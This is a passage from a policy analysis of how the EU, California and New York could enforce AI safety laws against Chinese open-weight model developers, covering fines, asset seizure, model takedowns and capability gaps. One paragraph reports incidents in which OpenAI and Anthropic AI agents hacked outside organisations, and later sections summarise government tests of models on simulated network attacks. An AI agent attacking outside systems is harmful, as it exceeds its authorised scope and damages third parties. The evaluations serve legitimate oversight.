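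DeepSeek has nevertheless done some work with the EU rules in mind. Its V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) uses terms from the Act, describing V4 as "a general-purpose AI model" and MIT as "a free and open-source license". The card's headings closely match the documentation form in the code of practice, which DeepSeek has not signed. The card gives little detail about the training data. It lists public internet data, licensed data and question-and-answer pairs, a small share of which may come from users, but names no dataset, website or crawler. DeepSeek promises in the card to comply with intellectual property law but does not mention opt-outs.

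DeepSeek's December risk policy is the closest any of the three companies has come to the code's safety framework. It appeared more than seven months after V4, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek assessed V4 this way before releasing it.

Public information reveals least about whether developers meet their systemic-risk duties. Providers send notifications, incident reports and safety frameworks to the AI Office through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Non-signatories use the same platform to report how they comply. Moonshot could therefore have notified the Commission about Kimi K3 without outsiders knowing. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would confirm K3's classification if K3 appeared on it.

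## Can fines and orders be enforced against a developer in China?

The Commission and the two attorneys general can seize money and property only where courts will help them, and Chinese courts almost certainly won't. A fine is therefore a real threat to Alibaba, which has assets in the EU and the United States, but a weak one to DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek's record in Europe suggests that a developer without local assets will still make changes to keep its customers, as long as the changes are inexpensive.

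### What the AI Office can do

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and demand access, including to source code, if the answers don't show whether the provider complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it require a provider to fulfil its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

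The Commission can fine even a provider that has met every duty in the last section. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also covers intentionally or negligently ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or disobeying an Article 93 measure. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters. But Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties, so the Commission would need a new decision to fine a company that kept disobeying.

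The developer of an open model would gain little by refusing the Commission access, since the Commission can test the published weights anyway. The Commission would still have to ask the developer what data it used and how it tested the model before release.

The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin informally, with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond.

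### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, and Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not identify (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

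Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent its copyright questions to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. It sent separate security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Alibaba and Moonshot fit the description of the recipients, but no Chinese provider appears to have confirmed receiving a request. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

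After August, the AI Accountability Lab found training summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. This is some indirect evidence that the requests worked on Chinese companies, but the three may already have planned to publish the summaries.

The only publicly named recipients of the Commission's information requests so far seem to be American. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission asked both companies for more details in November (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December, it does not appear to have fined any model provider or ordered one to withdraw a model.

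The European Commission's AI Office has few people for this work. Earlier in the year, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit using the new powers. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. But in late September the safety unit still had only about 40 people, and limited staff and money were hampering enforcement, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

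Outsiders can help find violations. The Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). For example, a German software company that had built a product on Kimi K3 could report that Moonshot had never given it the required documentation.

### Collecting a fine in the EU

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision ordering a company to pay is enforceable in every member state. If the company doesn't pay, the Commission takes the decision to the designated national authority, which checks only that it is authentic. Bailiffs can then seize property under that country's normal rules. The company can challenge the fine in the EU courts, but it must usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while the case continues.

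Bailiffs can seize money that others owe the company, as well as its buildings and equipment. If a payment firm in Dublin held a week of Moonshot's subscription income, the Commission could try to make the firm hand over that money. It could try the same with licence fees that a European host owed Moonshot.

Corporate structure makes fines harder to collect. If the Commission fined Alibaba's parent company, a data centre owned by a German subsidiary would not be the parent's property. Bailiffs might be able to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but a company in Hong Kong or Singapore may hold them instead. EU competition law lets the Commission fine a parent and its subsidiaries as one business. It's unclear whether the Commission could do the same for an AI model, because Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the "provider".

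### Collecting a penalty in the United States

An attorney general must first win a judgment, possibly by default. California could then ask a court to seize the developer's bank accounts and equipment in the state, and to order companies there to pay the state what they owe the developer. If Moonshot got the 30% share of K3 revenue it was reportedly seeking, a Californian host that earned $10 million from the model would owe Moonshot $3 million. That would cover the $2 million California could seek over a missing framework and transparency report.

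New York may have less to seize. Alibaba's listed shares belong to investors, not to Alibaba, and its known American data centres are in California and Virginia. New York's advantage is its many banks. In *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009), the state's highest court held that a judge can order a bank under the court's jurisdiction to bring in a debtor's property from abroad. But in *Motorola Credit v. Standard Chartered* (2014), the same court limited that power by treating each foreign branch as a separate entity, so an order served on a Chinese bank's New York branch would not freeze DeepSeek's account in Hangzhou.

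Enforcing the judgment in another state could also be difficult. American states must generally enforce each other's judgments, but penalties are a partial exception. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties from a Louisiana insurer that had not filed the returns Wisconsin required. In 1935 the Court weakened *Pelican* by holding that states must enforce each other's tax judgments, but it left open whether they must enforce penalties. New York would face this uncertainty if it fined a developer over a missing disclosure statement and tried to collect from the developer's data centre in Virginia.

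### Why courts abroad will not collect

Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal fines, regulatory penalties and taxes, because doing so would help a foreign government to govern. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in *The Antelope* (1825), writing that no country's courts "execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished penalties that punish an offence against the public from payments that compensate a private person. Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act go to the state, so they clearly belong to the first group.

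China's Civil Procedure Law lets courts recognise foreign judgments based on a treaty or reciprocity, provided the judgments do not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment in a private dispute over a share sale. A judgment ordering DeepSeek to pay California for breaking a safety law would be very different from that private dispute. The Commission's position is weaker still, because its fine is an administrative decision, not a court judgment. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention would not help, since it covers only civil and commercial matters and China has not joined it.

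The principle also protects companies from having European fines enforced in America. California and New York both have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and penalties, so the European Commission could not use them to collect an AI Act fine from Alibaba's data centre in California.

### Chinese limits on cooperation

A Chinese developer may also need its own government's permission to answer a foreign regulator's questions. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) forbids companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. In serious cases, breaking Article 36 can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about €625,000), and the authorities can suspend the company's business or revoke its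 licences. A company based in Hangzhou may fear these penalties more than a much larger European fine.

These rules should not prevent a developer from publishing a transparency report or a training summary, because it would be informing the public, not giving data to an investigator. They are a much bigger obstacle to answering an Article 91 request for internal test results, and perhaps to sending confidential summaries of internal risks to California or New York.

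Other Chinese laws can forbid companies from obeying foreign measures. The Ministry of Commerce's 2021 blocking rules deal mainly with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies trading with third countries, so they fit AI safety duties poorly. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added broader regulations on what it considers improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. These allow the authorities to forbid people to carry out a foreign measure. Beijing does not appear to have used either set of rules against the AI Act or the state laws. Calling the AI Act improper for covering models offered in Europe would be awkward for Beijing, because China's own rules on generative AI apply to foreign companies that serve the public in China.

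Western courts do not automatically accept Chinese law as an excuse for withholding records. In 2024 the European Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails held on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law prevented it from handing them over. The President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand, and an appeal failed in 2025. In 2019 a US federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea.

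The Commission had European offices to visit in both the Nuctech case and its case involving the shopping platform Temu. In July 2026 it sent formal objections to Temu's owner, PDD Holdings, and its EU operator over an alleged failure to cooperate with an unannounced inspection in Ireland, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The Temu case is under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, not the AI Act. The AI Office could not make a similar visit to DeepSeek, which has no European office.

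### Clearview AI: fines without payment

Clearview AI shows that a business with no European offices can ignore European fines for a long time. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine for them, which it sells mainly to police. European data-protection authorities concluded that this broke the GDPR or its British equivalent, even though Clearview was based in New York.

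| Country | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview does not appear to have paid any of them. The second French fine covers 52 days of delay, at €100,000 a day, in obeying an order to delete French residents' data. The Dutch authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Clearview's chief legal officer replied that the company had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

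Clearview did appeal the British fine, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled it. The tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies and their contractors. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. Three years after the fine, the regulator had established that the law covered Clearview but had not collected the money.

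Some authorities looked for people who were easier to reach than Clearview itself. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could be at risk if they travelled to Europe.

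Private claimants did better in Clearview's home country. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave people whose faces were in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. Unlike European regulators, the court had authority over Clearview and its assets.

### DeepSeek: orders with some effect

DeepSeek also had no offices in Europe, but it had customers there. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores when the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, issued its order on 30 January 2025, so the order was not the only reason for the removal. But within four months DeepSeek had appointed an EU representative under the data-protection law it had said did not apply to it.

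In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully transferring users' data to China or to remove its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The companies had to review her notice promptly, but it did not oblige them to remove the apps.

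DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers. The authority opened an investigation in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek offered to make the warnings more prominent and to provide them in Italian. In January 2026, the authority announced that it had made these commitments binding and closed the case without a fine. If DeepSeek breaks them, the authority can fine it up to €10 million.

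The German and Italian outcomes probably differed in large part because of how much DeepSeek would have had to change. It could add a warning for Italian users in an afternoon, whereas protecting German users' data from access in China would have meant changing where and how it ran the whole service. Most of the AI Act's basic duties are closer to the Italian case, since a training summary or a copyright policy takes some work but does not require a different product. DeepSeek would probably resist much more if the Commission ordered it to retrain a model.

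### The maximum fine and the assets within reach

A provider's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is larger, so the 3% applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Alibaba reported revenue of about 996 billion yuan for the year to March 2025, or roughly €125 billion at eight yuan to the euro. Its maximum fine would be about €3.7 billion.

Alibaba could argue that only the company behind Qwen is the provider. If that company were its cloud business, which had revenue of about 118 billion yuan in the same year, the maximum fine would be about €440 million. Using a later year's revenue would change the maximum far less than using the cloud business's revenue instead of the group's.

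Alibaba does not publish a total for its assets in the EU, which include a data centre in Germany and a logistics hub at Liège airport in Belgium. If its EU assets, including bank balances and money owed by customers, came to €500 million, they would cover the whole fine if the Commission based it on the cloud business's turnover, but only 13% if it used the group's. Still, Alibaba would find it very hard to leave a fine unpaid while running a large European business, because the Commission could keep seizing its income.

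A small laboratory with annual revenue of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its revenue (€3 million). If it earned a tenth of its revenue, €10 million a year, in the EU, a payment company holding two weeks of its EU revenue would have about €385,000, less than 3% of the maximum fine. The laboratory could also stop using that company as soon as it heard about the case.

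The small laboratory might do better to leave the European market. At a profit margin of 20%, it would make €2 million a year in profit there and need seven and a half years of sales to recover a €15 million fine. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would probably ask for less. But a large fine against a small company could lead it to withdraw a paid service that the authorities can supervise, while the model's weights remain online.

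State penalties are much smaller, so Alibaba would probably pay one of $1 million just to end the case. It agreed to pay more than $400 million to settle its New York shareholder suit.

| Release pattern | What an authority could seize | What else the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only release | Nothing known | Future sales in the state or the EU |
| Weights plus paid service | Customer payments and licence fees, if the authority acts quickly | Current customers, app-store access, business partners |
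| Weights plus local presence | The same, plus bank accounts, equipment and perhaps shares in subsidiaries | The same, plus the group's other business there |

### Does the wish to keep customers matter more?

The risk of losing customers probably gives DeepSeek and Moonshot a reason to comply. Clearview had no European customers and appears to have paid nothing. DeepSeek had many and made concessions to two Italian authorities, though neither could easily have collected a fine from it. These are only two companies, and they faced different demands, but the fines themselves explain little of the difference in how they responded.

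The European market is also becoming more valuable to Chinese developers. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs about 92% by switching to DeepSeek's V3. It also reports that European companies want alternatives to American models after the US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A large European customer may refuse to buy from a developer that the Commission has publicly found in breach of the AI Act, whether or not the developer pays the fine.

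But European demand for a Chinese model does not always bring its developer income. The more Europeans download DeepSeek's weights or use them through an American host, the less leverage regulators have from threatening DeepSeek's own service. Moonshot's licence fees, by contrast, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities where its hosts do business.

Chinese policy may weaken the incentive too. Huxiu warns that Beijing could restrict exports of frontier model weights if developers sign EU codes to expand in Europe. A developer would then have to weigh its European customers against its standing with the Chinese government, which can shut the company down.

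A developer that only uploads weights has no customers in the EU, so the Commission's only leverage is any plans the developer has to do business there. If the developer hopes to sell to European businesses later, it has a good reason to publish a training summary now, and an unpaid fine would make opening an office in Paris much riskier. If it has no such plans, it can ignore the fine, much as Clearview has.

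## Can access to released weights be cut off?

If a developer ignores a fine, the authorities can try to stop people from getting its model, but this only partly works with open weights. Most people get large models from a handful of hosts, so a model would become much harder to find and use if those hosts dropped it. But none of the three laws clearly lets an authority order a host to drop a model, and no order can recall the copies people already have.

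### The developer's own page

If the Commission used its power under Article 93 to order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot could delete the files from its Hugging Face account in minutes. Article 93 also mentions recall, which for an AI system means getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. But Moonshot could only ask people to delete the copies of the weights on their own computers.

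SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not provide for withdrawing a model. To have one withdrawn, even one above the laws' thresholds, an attorney general would need an injunction under a more general law. New York would have a better argument for an injunction than California because it prohibits deploying a frontier model without a disclosure statement.

The licence determines whether a developer can do more than delete its page. Moonshot could refuse to renew its separate agreements with the large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Alibaba has no such option for Qwen4-35B-A3B, because the Apache 2.0 licence expressly grants irrevocable rights. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, does not mention revocation, and a host would dispute any attempt at it.

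Deleting a model's repository may do little to cut off access. In August 2024, Runway, an American company that makes video-generation tools, removed its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face without explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from that address stopped working until someone changed the address. Other users still had the files, and a replacement soon appeared on the same site.

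### The main repository

If Moonshot refused to delete its page, the Commission would want Hugging Face to delete it, but the AI Act gives the Commission no direct way to require this. Importers and distributors of high-risk AI systems must stop supplying a system that breaks the rules, but the Act has no such roles for models. National authorities can sometimes order a website to remove content about a dangerous product, but the AI Act extends that power only to AI systems. An authority might therefore be able to order a repository to remove a dangerous chatbot, but not the model inside it.

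The state laws also leave out sites that host models, because they bind only the company that trained the model, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* confirms for New York. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) concluded that sites like Hugging Face fell between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI. Legislators have since placed duties on developers, but the gap for hosts remains.

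The Digital Services Act (DSA), the law under which Berlin's commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps, applies to companies that store information for their users. Hugging Face appears to accept that it is one of these companies, since its content policy gives EU users the right to an out-of-court settlement under the DSA, according to ConductAtlas. A host must let anyone report illegal content. Allen & Overy's *Layer two* explains that a report gives the host "actual knowledge" of an item if the report is clear enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality. A host that then leaves the item online can lose its immunity from liability. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that hosts do not have to search for illegal content themselves.

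It is unclear whether a model that breaks the AI Act counts as illegal content under the DSA. The DSA defines the term broadly, covering information that breaks EU law "in itself or in relation to an activity". Its preamble gives the sale of non-compliant products as an example. A complainant could argue that supplying Kimi K3 without the required documents is an unlawful activity and that the weights are the information supplied. Hugging Face could answer that the developer broke the law by not writing the documents, and that nothing in the file is illegal. The same file would become lawful once the developer published them.

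The host would also struggle to check such a complaint. It can see that a model page has no training summary, but it can't see whether the developer published one elsewhere or whether the model's training passed 10^25 FLOP. Under the DSA, a report gives the host actual knowledge only if the host can recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint from a publisher would probably fail that test. A Commission decision ordering Moonshot to withdraw the model would be much stronger, because the Commission would already have done the legal examination.

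Even if Hugging Face lost its immunity under the DSA, it would be liable only if some other law made it so, and the AI Act places no duty on the host of a model. A national court could order Hugging Face to remove the files, but it would need a basis in national or EU law, because the DSA regulates only the form of such orders. The Commission can more realistically hope that Hugging Face would not want to keep distributing a model that the EU had formally ordered off the market.

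**Immunity in the United States.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability under state law for what their users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and a judge ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court set aside the order against Yelp, mainly because of Section 230. An attorney general with a default judgment against Moonshot would face the same obstacle in trying to make Hugging Face remove Moonshot's weights. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and Congress could add other exceptions.

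### When hosts have removed models

A developer can use copyright to have some copies of its weights taken down. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had given only to approved researchers, leaked as a torrent, which users share directly between their computers. Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed copies, but the torrent stayed in circulation. A developer that had chosen an open licence could not use such notices against people who complied with it, and an attorney general could not send them because they do not own the copyright.

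Hugging Face has also removed models for its own reasons. Gorwa and Veale recount that in 2022 it blocked GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board, although the company had no content policy for such cases. More recently, it removed a model containing malicious code within two days of researchers reporting it, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026).

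Hugging Face has been slower to act on models for making sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some, but not all, of the models whose addresses the publication had sent it. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found signs of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces (apps that run models on the site) it audited. According to Brandstätter's *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026), the European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. Two days after AI Forensics' report came out, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask Hugging Face what it would do about the problem, but the letter did not order the company to act.

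A host that leaves up some tools for sexual abuse after receiving their exact addresses is unlikely to remove a popular language model because its developer has no copyright policy. No regulator appears to have had a Chinese language model removed from Hugging Face for breaking the AI Act or either state law.

### Blocking downloads by country

A repository can look up the country of each visitor's internet address and refuse downloads from certain places, instead of deleting the model worldwide. This suits a European order better, because users in Brazil or Japan would keep access to a model that is lawful there. Blocking individual American states is less accurate, since a phone or company network may appear to be in a different state from its user.

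But someone who wants the weights has to get past the block only once. A user in Lyon could do this with a VPN or get the files from a friend in Geneva. The repository would also have to block every copy that other users had uploaded.

### Copies and modified versions

Popular models have many copies. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen family had over 300,000 derivatives (versions that other people have modified or repackaged). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares Alibaba's figures with Hugging Face's, which are lower.

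| | Alibaba's figure | Hugging Face's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen downloads | More than 3 billion | 2,045 million in 2026 |
| Qwen derivatives | More than 300,000 | 151,448 |

Alibaba may also be counting other sites, such as its own repository, ModelScope. According to Hugging Face's report, which Constellation Research quotes, users added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, they would add another 33,000 to 38,000 during a six-month investigation.

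Other Chinese developers add to the total. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. In February, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people hold a copy. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one. The figures are good evidence that copies are widespread, but a regulator cannot use them to locate the copies.

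An order against the original developer does not bind the people who uploaded these versions, most of whom are not providers. The host could be ordered to remove copies if national law provided a basis. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a defamation case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content, even worldwide if international law allows it. A repository can find identical files automatically, but a compressed or fine-tuned version is a different file, so the host would have to identify it from its description or by examining the model. Uncensored language models are repackaged about 2.4 times each on average, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), so deleting one repository usually removes only one of several copies.

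The best measurements of what happens after a repository removes a model come from image models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 models made for purposes that the main repositories prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. When Civitai, the largest of these repositories, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, a large number of its models appeared the next day on an archive site called CivArchive. At the end of May 2026, 997 models that Civitai had removed were still available through the archive, about 12% of the models the researchers found there.

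That figure is not a survival rate, because the researchers could not count removed models that had disappeared everywhere. Most of the models were also small add-ons to a larger model, which are much easier to store than Kimi K3. No study appears to have measured how long large language models remain available after removal. Wang and colleagues also found that the archive kept many of its files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore have removed a large part of the collection by itself.

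### Cloud services

Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, which few users can run themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have offices, staff and bank accounts in the EU and the United States, so an authority could easily enforce an order against them. But the authority has no more legal basis for such an order than for one against Hugging Face, unless the cloud company builds the model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and so takes on duties under the AI Act.

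The federal government has considered going further than the states. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to deal with them. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped both plans. The White House's August AI framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

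Government purchasing rules may have more effect. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would forbid the Department of Defense to use models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or models substantially derived from theirs. In October the bill was still a proposal, and Chinese open models remained legal to sell and use commercially. If it passed, a cloud company with large defence contracts might drop the models to avoid having to prove which customers used them.

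### Computers that already hold the files

The remaining copies are on users' own machines, and no authority has a list of them. A company can run a downloaded model on computers with no internet connection, and after enough modification it becomes hard to tell which model it started from, as Tom's Hardware points out. A regulator could still act against a user it had identified. For example, a European authority could order a company to stop using an unlawful AI system built on the model. But the order would apply only to that company's system, and the authority would need another order for the next company.

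Companies can shut down closed models without having to find or persuade users. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined research papers that used language models and found 1,348 for which the major companies had shut down every closed model involved. Nobody can now repeat those experiments through an official service. Researchers who had used open weights could have kept the files.

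Removal also cannot undo harm that has already happened. If someone used a model to write malicious software in March, deleting the model in April would not affect the software. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that an attack may be hard to trace to a particular open model because the developer has no record of the attacker's activity.

### What removal can still achieve

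Removing weights from hosting sites works best against people who don't try very hard to find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that takedowns by major hosts are a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. Takedowns probably deter ordinary users too. A student choosing a model from a menu will pick another if Kimi K3 is missing, and a company's lawyers may forbid staff to download it from an unknown account.

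An order cutting off access would come too late within days for a model like Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding model, but it might still reach a very large model before many people had it. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) recorded 1.14 million downloads of Ornith within 25 days of its release. Tencent's much larger Hy3, with 299 billion parameters, had about 11,800 after two weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 2.8 terabytes and would take over six hours to download at a gigabit per second. But its files would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and one person with a copy could upload it again.

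Withdrawing a model also stops official updates, at least from the withdrawn page. Without improvements and security fixes, the model becomes less attractive over time, but people who keep using it miss those fixes and the developer's warnings about newly discovered risks. If the Commission's concern is a missing document, leaving the model up while Moonshot writes the document may be safer than forcing users onto unofficial copies.

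Authorities in Beijing have the most control over future releases. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported in July that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba and other companies, and that the limits could cover open models. A developer in Hangzhou could hardly defy such a limit with its next model, but even Beijing could not recall the Qwen and Kimi models that people abroad have already downloaded.

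## Does limited reach over foreign developers defeat the purpose of these laws?

If California, New York and the EU cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, their laws may burden the companies they can regulate for no benefit. This objection is largely right about misuse, because people who misuse models can switch to open-weight ones. It is weaker for accidents inside the leading companies and for early warning, since the most capable models still come from American companies.

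### The objection

A catastrophe could come from any sufficiently capable model, whoever trained it. Chinese open models are close behind the best closed ones, and none of the three laws can reliably prevent their release or recall copies afterward. If an American chatbot refuses to help a criminal, he can therefore download a Chinese model instead. On this view, the laws cost domestic companies money without making a catastrophe less likely.

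Published criticism usually makes only part of this argument. Perault and Ramaswamy object to the burden on American developers, and the White House's December 2025 order says that state rules hold back American AI companies. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official, says that AI policy experts have "scrutinized American models while giving China a free pass". But it calls for governments to test Chinese models more, not to free American companies from their duties.

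The burden of complying is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The state laws mostly require companies to explain the risks of their models, and don't stop even American companies from releasing dangerous ones. Whether limited reach defeats the laws' purpose therefore depends on how capable Chinese models are and whether the explanations are useful without similar ones from Chinese developers.

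### How far behind are the open models?

Evaluators usually measure the gap by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in overall capability from January 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found longer gaps. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

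Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's later comparison at Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, includes Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

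| Evaluator and test | Open model | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability | Leading open models from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, overall capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
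| Barry, combined hacking score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Most strong models now do well on the public questions, which may have ended up in their training data. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 also did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

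AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a different method, so it can't be used to tell whether the gap has since widened.

Kimi K3 is the best-tested of the very large Chinese models. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, and a week later the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one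 of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The test network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The result therefore falls well short of showing that K3 could cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident, which is one of the state laws' thresholds for a catastrophe.

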